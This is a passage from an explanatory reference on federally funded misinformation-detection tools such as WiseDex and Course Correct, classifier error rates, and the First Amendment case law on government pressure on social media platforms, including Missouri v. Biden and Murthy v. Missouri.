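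2. Skilled workers would write out the specific claim that a group of posts made, for example that Covid vaccines suppress the immune system. If a policy applied to some posts making the claim but not to others, they had to divide the claim further.
3. A subject expert would compile a "casebook" of arguments and evidence. A jury of laypeople would discuss it, decide whether the claim was misleading and rate its likely harm on a scale from 1 to 100.
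4. Other workers, helped by AI, would find search terms in several languages and label example posts as matching the claim or not.

A platform could then run the search terms itself, or send its posts to a "claim matcher" that returned the most likely claims, each with a confidence score. The platform would mark which claims broke its rules and set its own thresholds. Human reviewers would see the matching claims, and examples with explanations, before deciding.

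The team tested parts of this plan. In one pilot, workers wrote search terms for six claims in ten languages, and a second group checked the tweets that some of those terms retrieved. Depending on the search, between 15 and 60 percent of the tweets were directly about the claim. That is accurate enough to fill a review queue, and the plan accepted any term for which at least 10 percent of the results were relevant. It is far too inaccurate for automatic removal, since even in the best search, 40 of every 100 tweets were irrelevant.

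Several parties contributed to the labels. The casebook's expert had to rely on "trustworthy sources", and in a pilot an epidemiologist cited a Reuters fact-check and a web page from the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The CDC's view could therefore influence what counted as false without anyone at the CDC contacting a platform. In its public summary, WiseDex also invited government agencies to suggest claims for the database.

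However, the design had safeguards that platforms' own systems often lack. The casebooks would be public, a jury could send one back as biased, and outsiders could appeal with new evidence. On topics that divide Americans by party, the jury would include both Republicans and Democrats. The team based this on two surveys, of 676 and 660 people, in which Republicans trusted every kind of jury less than Democrats did but clearly preferred juries with members from both parties. Democrats considered such juries no better than randomly chosen ones.

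Platforms cared less about legitimacy than the researchers had expected. The team had originally planned to create a set of test posts judged by representative juries, which a company could cite when users accused it of bias. In interviews, eleven people connected with technology platforms told the team that they most wanted help with new claims and with languages other than English. The team kept the juries in its revised plan, but mainly as a step in building a search tool.

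Six potential customers, two of them very large platforms, expressed interest in trying the tool for reviewers. NSF then turned down the application, so the database never reached its planned 400 claims in the first year and 1,000 more in the second. According to WiseDex's archived website, the project ended in 2023.

### What 97 percent precision means in practice

Course Correct started with the same task, finding false claims, but gave the results to journalists. Washington State University's *Team earns $5 million grant to develop tool to identify misinformation* (2022) describes a dashboard that would show which falsehoods were spreading, help reporters correct them, and test in real time whether the corrections worked. The team planned to run some of those tests through paid advertisements on Facebook and Twitter, according to WisPolitics' *UW-Madison researchers win grant to combat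 misinformation about COVID*. The project would therefore be a customer of the platforms, and its corrections would leave the original posts in place.

The first grant's summary, quoted in The College Fix's *Feds give professors $5.7M to develop tool to combat misinformation*, was about detecting posts that expressed scepticism about elections or hesitancy about vaccines. Later publicity concerned food safety. Michael Wagner, the project's leader, said in University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Course Correct Working to Help the Public Understand Accurate Information* that corrections often work much better on apolitical subjects such as raw milk. The change also made the project easier to defend in Washington. The project's dashboard was later renamed Chime In. Washington State University's *Don’t read all about it* reports that people who saw corrections were less likely than a control group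 to believe a falsehood or repost it.

These accounts give no accuracy figure for the dashboard. But Srijan Kumar, a Georgia Tech computer scientist on the team, co-wrote two papers on replies to vaccine misinformation that show how researchers build and measure this kind of classifier. For *Corrective or Backfire* (2024), the group trained a language model to sort tweets into two categories, using 13,432 tweets that earlier researchers had labelled. The classifier scored 97.2 percent for precision and 97.9 percent for recall, higher than most moderation systems are likely to reach. The group then ran it on about 14.1 million tweets, and it flagged 1.5 million.

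The precision figure probably does not carry over to those 1.5 million. Misinformation made up 36 percent of the labelled tweets but must have been much rarer in the full collection, where the classifier flagged only about 11 percent. When misinformation is rarer, false alarms make up a larger share of the flags. Suppose the test tweets had the same mix as the labelled ones. The published scores then imply that the classifier wrongly flagged about 1.6 percent of the tweets that were not misinformation. If it made errors at the same rates everywhere, the true share of misinformation in the full collection, *s*, satisfies

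0.979*s* + 0.016(1 − *s*) = 0.108

This gives an *s* of a little under 10 percent. Precision falls to about 87 percent, and roughly 200,000 tweets would be wrongly flagged. This estimate is optimistic because classifiers usually do worse on material that differs from their training examples.

The group's earlier paper, *Reinforcement Learning-based Counter-Misinformation Response Generation* (2023), suggests how much human checking can change a classifier's results. The researchers read 1,655 tweets that a similar classifier had flagged and kept only 798. They removed retweets and tweets in other languages as well as false positives, so the other 857 can't all be counted as classifier errors. A few thousand wrong labels may do little harm in a study of how people reply to falsehoods, but a platform that deleted everything the classifier flagged would also delete the posts it had wrongly labeled.

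### Faked images and foreign propaganda

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon, worked on detecting faked images, a problem with firmer answers. Its Media Forensics programme began in 2016 and a successor, Semantic Forensics, in 2020. Teams at universities and companies built software to look for traces of editing in an image's pixels, for shadows or reflections that break the laws of physics, and for details that conflict with other evidence, such as the weather on the day of a supposed photograph. Under the later programme, researchers also looked for mistakes typical of image generators, such as mismatched earrings, and tried to work out where a fake came from and whether its maker meant harm.

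Researchers can test such software on fakes they make themselves, so they know the right label for every image without consulting a health agency or a jury. Knowing that an image is fake does not show whether it is harmful, because a doctored photograph may be propaganda, satire or an advertisement. An authentic photograph can also mislead if it has a false caption. DARPA intended the programme's tools mainly for intelligence analysts and investigators, but in March 2024 it published a catalogue of them for anyone to build on.

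The State Department's Global Engagement Center, which had the task of countering foreign propaganda abroad, ran Disinfo Cloud, an online directory of tools for detecting or countering disinformation. It also held contests with small prizes. The directory included NewsGuard, which had won $25,000 in a 2020 contest on Covid disinformation. The Global Disinformation Index, a British non-profit, won $100,000 in a 2021 contest called the U.S.-Paris Tech Challenge. Much of the public information about these arrangements came from a lawsuit that two conservative outlets brought against the State Department in 2023. *What the Murthy v. Missouri and Daily Wire Consent Decrees Do—and Don’t—Establish* (DiResta, 2026) summarises both sides' claims. DiResta, a disinformation researcher whom House Republicans have criticised, is openly sceptical of the suit.

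Both organisations rated whole news outlets instead of single posts. NewsGuard's journalists read each site and scored it out of 100 on nine criteria, such as whether it repeatedly published false content and whether it corrected errors. For years, a site that scored below 60 got a red label. Readers could see the label in a browser, and advertisers could use the scores to decide where to spend. The Global Disinformation Index used software and human reviewers to estimate each outlet's "risk" and sold advertising companies a list of sites to avoid. In December 2022 it published a list of the ten American outlets it rated riskiest, all of them conservative or libertarian. Nobody can calculate precision and recall for ratings like these because there is no independent list of the right answers. One can check whether two raters agree, but they may agree because they share a bias.

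The government told the court that the center had "never funded, promoted, nor encouraged the use of technologies targeting" Americans or the outlets that sued. NewsGuard stated that no State Department money had paid for its ratings of domestic media. The plaintiffs acknowledged this statement but answered, according to DiResta, that videos and posts funded by the center had promoted NewsGuard's ratings in general. If so, the money and the publicity went to different NewsGuard products, and a potential customer in the United States might not have noticed the difference.

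There is no public evidence that any platform moderated posts with WiseDex or Course Correct. According to WiseDex's application, Meedan was already supplying technology to WhatsApp's fact-checking programmes, but that does not show that WhatsApp used anything from Co-Insights. The ratings firms did have customers. In 2019, Microsoft added NewsGuard's labels to its mobile Edge browser as an option that readers could switch on. Microsoft's advertising business, Xandr, used the Global Disinformation Index's list until Microsoft suspended the arrangement in early 2023 after critical press reports. Both products were commercial, and the government's prizes were small compared with a ratings business's running costs.

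### The House report and the replies

On 6 February 2024 the Republican majority on the House Judiciary Committee and its Select Subcommittee on the Weaponization of the Federal Government published a staff report, *The Weaponization of the National Science Foundation*. The report argued that NSF was funding AI-powered "censorship and propaganda tools" that governments and large technology companies could use to restrict some viewpoints and promote others. AI was important to this argument because software can filter a whole platform.

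The staff's best evidence about purpose came from the researchers' words. In notes for an early pitch to NSF, the Michigan team had offered platforms a way of "externalizing the difficult responsibility of censorship". According to the staff, other researchers had privately acknowledged that this work was inherently political and a form of censorship. The MIT-led team had told NSF that "broad swaths of the public" could not tell truth from fiction online, and had named veterans, military families, older people, and rural and indigenous communities as especially vulnerable. The staff also accused researchers of using bad publicity to push platforms that moved too slowly.

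A second charge was concealment. In February 2023 the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative news service, published a story that linked to videos about Track F. The foundation's *Emails Show How Biden Officials Considered Covering Up Censorship Activities* reports that the next day Michael Pozmantier, the track's manager at NSF, wrote of trying to take the videos down or lock the page. Notes from later planning sessions include advice to grant recipients to call their work "pro-democracy" and "non-ideological", give examples from both sides and "use sports metaphors". Participants also discussed a list of media outlets to avoid, and at least one Michigan researcher objected because of how it would look.

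NSF told the Washington Examiner that it "does not engage in censorship" and had no role in content policies. Its director, Sethuraman Panchanathan, had made a similar denial at a Senate hearing, which the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Demands Answers on Taxpayer-Funded Censorship* quotes. NSF answered the charge of concealment by telling the Daily Caller News Foundation that it had never tried to mislead anyone. It said that the media strategy violated its official policy, that its leaders had not known about the strategy, and that nobody was using it. NSF thus effectively admitted that the strategy had existed. Its reply left open whether an agency that keeps out of content policy should pay for software that enforces such policies.

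Wagner told The College Fix that "our project censors exactly no one", which is a strong answer for a dashboard that helps reporters publish corrections. Resnick referred the same reporter to the argument on WiseDex's website that companies already had misinformation policies and enforced them unevenly. This is a fair description of WiseDex, but it does not fully answer the objection. If a new tool raises the share of rule-breaking posts that a platform catches from 30 percent to 80 percent, many more people lose an audience under the same rule. Whether that is an improvement depends on the rule and on how often the tool is wrong.

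In *Ranking Members Lofgren, Foushee, and Stevens React to Republican Judiciary Committee Targeting* (2024), released by Rep. Valerie Foushee's office, three Democrats on the House Science Committee, which oversees NSF, accused the Judiciary Committee of intimidating scientists. They said that some researchers, including students, had received death threats. Academic research is protected speech too, so this is also a complaint about jawboning, in this case against misinformation research. The Judiciary Committee had the power to act on its criticism, and it subpoenaed NSF the day the report came out.

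The House staff made a good case that NSF had paid for at least one tool whose main purpose was to make platforms enforce their misinformation rules more fully. They gave much less evidence that any of the four tools had removed a post, and NSF had refused to fund the building of one of them, WiseDex.

### When the government pays

Judges reviewing a subsidy may have to decide whether the recipient's conduct counts as the government's own or, as a separate question, whether the government was allowed to give the money on the terms it set.

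In *Rendell-Baker v. Kohn* (1982), the Supreme Court held that a private school was not a state actor when it fired several staff members, even though public funds covered at least 90 percent of its budget. The school took students whom ordinary schools could not handle, and the fired staff argued that it had punished them for speaking out. Chief Justice Warren Burger compared the school to a company that builds roads or ships for the government, whose decisions remain its own even if it has no other customer. The state regulated the school closely but had played no part in the firings. Justice Thurgood Marshall dissented, arguing that the school was in effect acting for the state, which funded it, supervised it and relied on it to carry out the state's own duties.

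The decision shields private recipients such as Meedan and MIT. Federal grants made up a much smaller share of MIT's budget, and even full federal funding would not have bound it to the First Amendment. Michigan and Wisconsin are public universities, so the First Amendment binds them whoever pays for their research. But a public body may publish its opinion that a claim is false, since *Bantam Books* did not forbid official lists that carry no threat.

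Critics of the grants have a better precedent in *Norwood v. Harrison* (1973). Mississippi lent free textbooks to all pupils, including those at private schools that excluded Black children. Chief Justice Burger, writing for a unanimous Court, called it axiomatic that a state may not "induce, encourage or promote" private conduct that the Constitution forbids to the state itself. Although the program was decades old and treated every pupil alike, Mississippi had to stop supplying segregated schools because the books helped them operate.

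The two cases are consistent because the plaintiffs sued different defendants. The fired staff in *Rendell-Baker* sued a private school for violating the Constitution and lost. The parents in *Norwood* sued the state, and the Court cut off the state's help to private schools without ruling that the schools themselves had violated the Constitution. Someone whose post disappeared because of a publicly funded classifier would therefore do better to sue the agency than the platform.

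It is uncertain how far *Norwood* reaches beyond race. Read literally, its rule against encouraging private censorship would stop a mayor from asking a newspaper to drop a false story, a request the First Amendment plainly allows. The Constitution also does not affirmatively protect racial exclusion by a school, but it may well protect a platform's choice of what to publish. A judge might therefore limit *Norwood* to aid with a strong tendency to cause suppression, or require the "significant encouragement" described in *Blum v. Yaretsky*. Critics can fairly argue, however, that a subsidy is material help, like the books Mississippi provided, and so goes further than a mayor's opinion.

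### Choosing what to fund

The government has wide freedom to choose which projects to fund. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that federal officials could fund family-planning clinics and forbid the funded programme to counsel patients about abortion. The Court treated this as a decision to pay for one activity and not another. The clinics could still discuss abortion in a separate programme with other money. Justice Harry Blackmun argued in dissent that the rules discriminated by viewpoint because they allowed doctors to speak on only one side of the question.

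In *NEA v. Finley* (1998), the Court upheld a law that told the National Endowment for the Arts to consider "general standards of decency" when making grants. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor read the law as advice to the agency, not as a ban, and warned that the case would be different if officials used grants to penalise disfavoured viewpoints. Justice Antonin Scalia agreed with the result but argued that government may favour whatever opinions it likes when it spends its own money.

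These decisions make it hard to challenge Track F over its choice of subject. NSF may fund research on correcting vaccine myths without equally funding people who believe them. But both cases concerned which speech the government would pay for, not a grant for technology that could take away a third party's audience. A court could reasonably treat such a grant as a different problem.

The government has less freedom when it tries to control what recipients say outside the funded work. A grant term that does this is an unconstitutional condition, meaning that it makes the recipient give up a constitutional right to receive a benefit. The leading modern example is *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013). Congress had funded work against HIV and AIDS overseas but required many recipients to adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. Some recipients feared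 that this would alienate the sex workers they were trying to help. The Court struck down the requirement by six votes to two. Chief Justice John Roberts distinguished conditions that define what the programme pays for from conditions that use the money to regulate speech outside the programme. Because the organisations had to adopt the policy as their own, they could not drop it when they spent private money.

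Scalia replied in dissent that a government fighting a disease may want partners who share its views, and that no one has to take the grant. It can also be hard to tell whether a condition falls within the programme, because an agency can describe almost any demand as part of it. In Track F, NSF could insist that a team spend its grant on detecting false claims, but it could not make the researchers promise to condemn vaccine sceptics in their newspaper articles. The list of media outlets to avoid would have raised the same problem if NSF had made it a term of the grants, but the published accounts describe only a discussion.

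### One classifier under three assumptions

Suppose NSF had paid for WiseDex's second phase, and the database included the claim that Covid vaccines suppress the immune system. A nurse writes online that several patients have had more colds since their boosters. The claim matcher gives the post a score of 0.8.

If no platform has adopted the tool, and none adopted WiseDex, the post stays up and the nurse has lost nothing. A court would dismiss the nurse's suit for lack of standing, and federal taxpayers can rarely sue just because they dislike how the government spends money. A researcher whose own application failed might have a claim, but only with evidence that NSF penalised a viewpoint and didn't just prefer a better project. Otherwise the remedy is political, because Congress can stop the funding.

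Suppose next that a platform freely adopts the tool, decides that the claim breaks its health policy, sets the threshold at 0.7 and removes the nurse's post. The removal is private under *Rendell-Baker*, and the platform also chose the rule and the threshold, much as Twitter applied its own policy in *O'Handley*. The nurse could sue NSF and rely on *Norwood*. She or he might be able to use the claim matcher's logs to show that the funded tool caused the removal, which is better evidence than most people in this position get. NSF would still probably win, because it paid for a general tool and left the claims and the rules to others.

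That answer becomes less secure as the agency gets more involved in deciding what is labeled false. If the CDC had accepted WiseDex's invitation and submitted 50 claims, and NSF had paid the team to profile those first, the government would have supplied both the list of falsehoods and the means of finding them. It would still have made no threat, and the platform could still have ignored all 50 claims. A judge who thinks only coercion matters would rule for the agencies, but one who takes *Norwood*'s words seriously might not, particularly if all the claims came from one side of a political argument.

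The third possibility is that an official urges the platform to adopt the tool. Pointing out that it is free and may help is persuasion, but threatening trouble with a merger if the platform declines is coercion under *Bantam Books*. The threat would be just as unlawful if a private company had paid for the classifier. An offer of something in return is harder to judge, because Watford's opinion in *O'Handley* allows for incentives strong enough to overwhelm a company. The classifier alone would hardly be such an incentive for a large platform, since the grant was for $5 million and Meta's revenue in 2023 was about $135 billion. A small platform with two moderators might find a free tool much harder to refuse, though that could simply be because the tool was useful.

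An official who recommends a classifier can affect far more speech than one who flags individual posts. WiseDex planned 1,400 claim profiles within two years, and a popular claim could match thousands of posts, most of them written after the official recommended the classifier. The tests for coercion do not include this difference in scale as a factor.

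## Federal contacts with platforms and Missouri v. Biden, 2020 to 2024

Between 2020 and 2022, federal officials asked social media companies to act on particular posts and pressed the companies to change the rules and ranking systems that apply to every post. Two states with Republican attorneys general and five social media users sued dozens of officials over both practices in *Missouri v. Biden*. A trial judge and an appeals court ruled mostly for the plaintiffs. In June 2024 the Supreme Court reversed because none of the plaintiffs had standing, so it did not decide whether the officials had broken the law.

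The contacts began under President Donald Trump, whose first term ended on 20 January 2021. Agencies in his administration gave the election warnings of 2020, while most of the pressure over vaccines came from the administration of President Joe Biden.

### Reports of single posts

The FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect election systems, contacted platforms about elections. The FBI told them about foreign influence campaigns and about posts that gave the wrong polling hours or the wrong way to vote by mail. CISA forwarded suspicious posts that local election officials had sent it, a practice it called "switchboarding". According to the US Supreme Court's *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), CISA typically added that it would take no action, "favorable or unfavorable", based on the company's decision. It stopped switchboarding in mid-2022.

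Researchers ran a similar reporting system called the Election Integrity Partnership. Four organisations, including the Stanford Internet Observatory, formed it 100 days before the 2020 election. According to the partnership's report, *The Long Fuse*, they wanted election officials, agencies, researchers and platforms to exchange information in real time. The partnership flagged about 4,800 web addresses, and platforms labelled, removed or partly blocked 35 percent of them, according to InfluenceWatch, an advocacy site. Most came from right-of-centre sources.

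The government played a limited part in this. ADN America reports that the partnership's own analysts filed about four in five of its reports. Another 16 percent came from the Center for Internet Security, a group with federal funding that mostly relayed complaints from election officials. The State Department's Global Engagement Center filed some too. Two of the *Missouri* plaintiffs sued the researchers in a separate case.

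The CDC met with platforms about Covid-19 and sent them examples of false posts, sixteen of them in one email. White House officials were blunter. In April 2021 Rob Flaherty, the White House director of digital strategy, asked Facebook about a popular video in which the television host Tucker Carlson questioned a Covid vaccine. Facebook replied that the video did not break its rules badly enough to be removed, but that it would be demoted. "How was this not violative?" Flaherty asked, adding that "last time we did this dance, it ended in an insurrection", a reference to the attack on the Capitol that January.

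### Requests to change rules and ranking

In *State of Missouri v. Biden* (2023), the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Louisiana, Mississippi and Texas, counted at least twelve requests from Flaherty for details of Facebook's moderation. He asked how much content Facebook was demoting and how well demotion worked. In March 2021 his colleague Andy Slavitt told the company that the White House was "considering our options on what to do about it". Facebook promised to reduce the spread of posts that discouraged vaccination, while acknowledging that people's stories about their own experiences were often true.

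That spring Flaherty forwarded a paper by outside researchers that was "informing thinking" at the White House. It proposed progressively harsher penalties for accounts that repeatedly posted misinformation and changes that would make anti-vaccine material harder to find. Facebook rejected some of these proposals but agreed to demote a wider range of content more strongly.

The demands became public in July 2021. Surgeon General Vivek Murthy, the government's chief public health spokesman, issued an advisory that asked platforms to redesign their recommendation algorithms and punish accounts that repeatedly broke their rules. The next day, Biden said that platforms were "killing people". Within days, the White House communications director said the administration was reviewing whether to amend Section 230, which limits platforms' liability for what users post.

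In August Facebook told the Surgeon General's office about several changes:

- It would demote Covid posts more strongly if fact-checkers had rated them "Partly False" or "Missing Context".
- Each removal of a Covid post would count towards the number of violations at which it demoted the whole page, group or account.
- It would stop recommending pages linked to an account or group that it had removed for Covid misinformation.

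Software can apply rules like these to millions of posts that no official has seen. The second rule also makes a single mistake more harmful, because a wrongful removal brings the user closer to a penalty on everything else they post.

The CDC influenced platforms' moderation rules without making demands. Facebook approached the agency for information in early 2020, and platforms often asked it whether a claim was true. One company wrote that it could remove several claims "as soon as the CDC debunks them". A single answer from the agency could decide how a platform treated every post that repeated a claim. In November 2021, after working with the CDC, Facebook added the claim that the COVID-19 vaccine was unsafe for children to its list of false claims subject to removal.

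The FBI also affected platforms' rules. Shortly before the 2020 election, it warned platforms that Russia might hack and leak documents, and some then banned hacked material. A month before the vote, several platforms suppressed a newspaper report about a laptop belonging to Joe Biden's son Hunter because they believed the material came from a Russian hack-and-leak operation.

### How far the companies went along

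Platforms refused many requests. Several times they told the White House that a post it had flagged did not break their rules. When Slavitt complained about a meme suggesting that vaccines might cause harm, a Facebook executive answered that removing such content would be "a significant incursion into traditional boundaries of free expression". According to the Fifth Circuit, 50 percent of FBI reports led to removals. Neither this figure nor California's 98 percent comes with a removal rate for posts that no official had flagged.

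The companies also had their own reasons to moderate. Facebook had been removing some false health claims since 2018 and started deleting false claims about Covid cures in January 2020, a year before Biden took office.

Facebook's internal emails, which the House Judiciary Committee obtained by subpoena, are the best evidence that pressure mattered. After the "killing people" remark, staff wrote that refusing to move would mean growing acrimony with the White House. That did not seem "a great place" to be, given the "bigger fish we have to fry" with the White House, such as a dispute with the European Union over data transfers. Staff made the same calculation as the radio stations in 1971 and looked for moves that would show they were "trying to be responsive". The August changes followed.

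The emails also cast doubt on part of the Supreme Court's chronology. The majority wrote that Facebook expanded its Covid rules in early February 2021, before White House officials had contacted it. That same month, Facebook banned posts claiming that the virus had leaked from a laboratory, a ban it later dropped. But an internal Facebook document attributes the ban partly to "tense conversations with the new Administration". Either the contacts began earlier than the court record showed or the document has the events in the wrong order.

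Meta and Google both later complained to the committee. In August 2024 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote to its Republican chairman that senior Biden officials had pressured Meta for months over Covid posts, including humour and satire. He called the pressure wrong but said the decisions to remove posts had been Meta's own. Google's lawyers wrote in September 2025 that the administration had pressed the company about content that did not violate its policies, and that Google had kept enforcing those policies independently. The letters are better evidence that the pressure occurred than of its effect. The companies were also writing to politicians who had power over them and clearly wanted to hear about Democratic censorship.

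### The injunction of 4 July 2023

The attorneys general of Missouri and Louisiana sued in May 2022. The trial judge, Terry Doughty, let them collect documents and question officials under oath before he ruled, and this produced most of the emails. He then issued a preliminary injunction. Fortune (2023) quotes his comparison of the government to "an Orwellian 'Ministry of Truth'".

In *Missouri v. Biden* (2023), the US District Court for the Western District of Louisiana barred officials at the White House and many agencies from ten kinds of conduct. They could not urge or encourage a platform "in any manner" to remove or reduce protected speech, or to change its guidelines for doing so. They could not flag protected posts, ask what had happened to posts they had flagged earlier, or work with the Election Integrity Partnership to get posts removed. Eight exceptions to the order allowed them,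 among other things, to report crimes, security threats and posts that misled voters about voting procedures.

FIRE, a free-speech group, welcomed the ruling because the record showed that the government had "aggressively leaned" on the companies. Other civil libertarians called the order a prior restraint, and its wording supports that objection. It would have barred a CDC scientist from politely emailing a platform to explain why a popular claim was false and suggest removing it, though *Bantam Books* and *O'Handley* forbid only threats. The New Republic's *A Judge Says Biden Can't Scold Social Media Firms* reports that the State Department cancelled a meeting with Facebook about the security of the 2024 election.

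### What the Fifth Circuit kept

The Fifth Circuit threw out nine of the ten prohibitions and rewrote the remaining one. Its judges noted that Doughty's wording left unclear whether the Surgeon General could publicly urge platforms to keep cigarette advertisements away from children. The order allowed this under its exception for public speech but also forbade it under its ban on urging platforms to change their guidelines.

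The judges then asked whether each office had probably coerced the platforms or "significantly encouraged" them, which they took to mean exercising "active, meaningful control" over the platforms' decisions.

| Office | Coercion | Significant encouragement |
|---|---|---|
| White House and Surgeon General | Yes | Yes |
| FBI | Yes | Yes |
| CDC | No | Yes |
| CISA | No finding | Yes |
| State Department and Dr Anthony Fauci's institute | No | No |

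The finding against the White House had the firmest basis. Its officials had made urgent demands, repeated them when Facebook resisted, and talked about changing the laws the company depended on. The finding that the FBI had coerced platforms was much weaker. The judges conceded that the agency's messages were not plainly threatening and did not plainly mention a penalty, and they relied heavily on its law enforcement power. On that reasoning, almost any FBI request to a platform could count as a threat.

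The CDC's case is a closer call. The Fifth Circuit reasoned that platforms, unlike the nursing homes in *Blum v. Yaretsky*, were applying standards the government had helped write. But a company that asks an expert agency for facts and remains free to ignore the answer has not obviously lost control of its decisions. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, noted that few appeals courts had ruled against the government for encouragement without coercion.

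The 8 September 2023 version of the injunction covered only the White House, the Surgeon General, the CDC and the FBI, Michigan Public (2023) reported. The judges added CISA on 3 October after a rehearing, and Techdirt mocked them for doing so in a single new paragraph with almost no explanation. The final order barred these offices from coercing or significantly encouraging platforms to suppress protected speech, "including through altering their algorithms". It therefore prohibited threats over a classifier's threshold as well as threats over a single post. The Supreme Court put the order on hold while it considered the case.

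### Why no plaintiff had standing

Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote for six justices, three appointed by Republican presidents and three by Democrats. The plaintiffs had to show an injury that was traceable to officials and that a court order would remedy, which was hard for two reasons. Platforms, which were not defendants, had restricted the posts, so the plaintiffs had to link those decisions to officials. They also wanted an order governing future conduct, so they had to show a substantial risk of another such injury soon.

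Barrett first considered past injuries, because someone whom the government has already silenced can more easily show that it may do so again. The Supreme Court required evidence that a particular official had pressed a particular platform about a topic before that platform suppressed a particular plaintiff's speech on it. Neither lower court had made such a finding about any post. The Fifth Circuit had instead reasoned that because the government ran a long pressure campaign and platforms suppressed views it disliked, the campaign had probably contributed to the suppression. Barrett objected that the platforms had restricted similar posts before the campaign and still refused some of officials' requests during it.

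She also wrote that many of Doughty's factual findings "unfortunately appear to be clearly erroneous". He had found that Twitter set up a streamlined channel for White House "censorship requests". In the emails he cited, an official had asked Twitter to remove an account impersonating Biden's granddaughter, and Twitter had told the official about a portal for similar problems. Doughty had also counted demands from members of Congress, who were not defendants. He had found that Facebook agreed to censor posts that its policies allowed, when Facebook had said that some posts qualified for milder measures than removal. This last correction matters less than the others, because demoting a post still reduces its audience.

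Most of the plaintiffs then failed on the details.

| Plaintiff | Restriction | Gap in the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Missouri and Louisiana | Facebook demoted a Louisiana legislator's post about children and the vaccine | No date, so Facebook may have acted before it consulted the CDC |
| Three doctors critical of lockdowns or vaccine mandates | Twitter and LinkedIn restricted some of their posts | They relied on White House messages to Facebook, and nothing showed any White House contact with LinkedIn |
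| Jim Hoft, who runs the news site The Gateway Pundit | Twitter acted on a post with photographs of Hunter Biden | Twitter applied a rule on private images, not hacked material, and Hoft's brother had posted it |

Jill Hines, who campaigned in Louisiana against mask and vaccine mandates, came closest to linking Facebook's restrictions to federal pressure. Facebook deleted one of her groups in July 2021, three months after the White House had suggested that it stop recommending groups with a history of vaccine misinformation. But Facebook had replied that it already recommended no health groups, and the suggestion was about recommending groups, not deleting them. In 2023 Facebook warned Hines for reposting Robert F. Kennedy Jr. The White House had wanted the accounts of Kennedy and eleven others removed, but nobody had asked Facebook to punish people who reposted them.

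Hines had somewhat stronger evidence linking her restrictions to the CDC. In May 2022, Facebook restricted her account over an article about heart inflammation in vaccinated teenagers. A year earlier, the CDC had warned Facebook about "unsubstantiated" claims of new side effects, though there was no evidence that it had named this claim. Barrett acknowledged that Hines had "one or two potentially viable links". But Facebook had been reducing the reach of her pages since October 2020, before Biden's White House had contacted the company.

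Even if those links held, Hines needed to show that she was at risk of future harm when she joined the suit in August 2022. By then the White House had nearly stopped writing to platforms about Covid, and the CDC had ended its regular meetings with them. The FBI was still contacting platforms about elections, and Hoft was the only plaintiff who planned to post about them. To be harmed, he would have had to post something that matched an FBI concern, on a platform that the FBI then pressed and that acted because of that pressure.

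The last difficulty was the remedy. Barrett accepted that Facebook might still be enforcing rules it had adopted under pressure, but an order against the officials would not make Facebook drop those rules, because it was not a party and could keep them. She also rejected the plaintiffs' claim of a right to hear people whom platforms had silenced, because it would let every social media user sue over everyone else's posts.

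A claim for damages would not have required the plaintiffs to show a risk of future harm. As Barrett noted, the cause of the past restrictions would then have been "the whole ball game". But federal law gives people almost no way to collect damages from federal officials for violating the First Amendment, so an injunction was the only practical remedy.

### Justice Alito's dissent

Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch, narrowed the case to one plaintiff, Hines; one platform, Facebook; and a few White House officials. He reasoned that if Hines could sue those officials over Facebook, the Court had to decide whether they had acted lawfully.

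He argued that Facebook makes its moderation decisions under its policies. The White House had pushed Facebook to tighten its policies on the subject Hines wrote about, and Facebook had then restricted her for writing about it. He concluded that the tighter policies must have affected at least some of its decisions to restrict her, and that she did not have to identify which ones.

Alito relied mainly on *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), a challenge to a plan to ask about citizenship in the census. New York feared that immigrants would not reply and that the state would lose federal money and a seat in Congress. The Court let the state sue because the question would predictably keep some households from replying, even though the state could not identify which ones. Barrett answered that the trial judge in that case had found good evidence that the question itself lowered response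 rates. The trial judge in *Murthy* had made no comparable finding, and Hines had not claimed some of the links that Alito drew for her.

On whether the pressure would continue, Alito wrote that the White House's threats "did not come with expiration dates". In June 2022, Facebook offered to stop sending reports on Covid posts, but Flaherty asked it to continue and it agreed. Officials made most of their demands in private, and the emails came out only through the lawsuit and a congressional subpoena. This is a problem for the majority's approach, because people can rarely prove secret pressure while it continues, and once they have proof, a judge may rule that it has stopped. Alito warned that a coercive campaign "carried out with enough sophistication" might escape review.

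Alito is more persuasive about the past than about the remedy. Months of White House pressure, followed by stricter rules, probably affected at least some of the restrictions on Hines. It is much less clear how an injunction in 2023 would have helped her, because Facebook was still applying its rules after the White House had disbanded its Covid team.

### When a classifier made the decision

The majority's test works best when an official flags one post and there is a message identifying it, as in *O'Handley*. A change to a classifier can affect thousands of people without leaving any of them similar evidence.

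The hypothetical classifier from the start of this reference removes 2,000 posts at a threshold of 0.9 and 4,000 at 0.7. Suppose the company lowered the threshold from 0.9 to 0.7 after officials told it to do more. Half of the 4,000 posts would have been removed anyway, so someone who knows only that the classifier removed their post has a 50 percent chance of having lost it because of the change. Someone whose post was true has a stronger case, because 400 of the 500 true posts removed, or 80 percent, were removed only because of the lower threshold.

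They must still show that the officials caused the change, since the company may have had its own reasons. If, on the evidence, there is a 60 percent chance that the officials caused it, the chance that their pressure removed a given author's true post is 0.8 × 0.6, or 48 percent. A judge who reads "likely" as more than 50 percent would rule against all 500 authors, even though, on the same figures, the pressure would on average have removed 240 true posts.

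If the company had kept each post's score, an author whose post scored 0.8 could prove that the lower threshold had removed it, and the chance would rise to 60 percent. The effect of retraining is harder to prove than that of a new threshold, because someone would have to run the old model on the post, and the company may not have saved that model. An author whose post was demoted may not even know that it was.

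The census case suggests another way to prove the link. A trial judge could compare how often a platform restricted posts on a topic before and after an official's demand about it, while allowing for changes in what people were posting. A sharp jump in restrictions soon after the demand, and only on that topic, would be evidence that the platform had reacted predictably. But the plaintiffs would need the platform's data, which a judge would have to order the company to produce.

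### Later rulings

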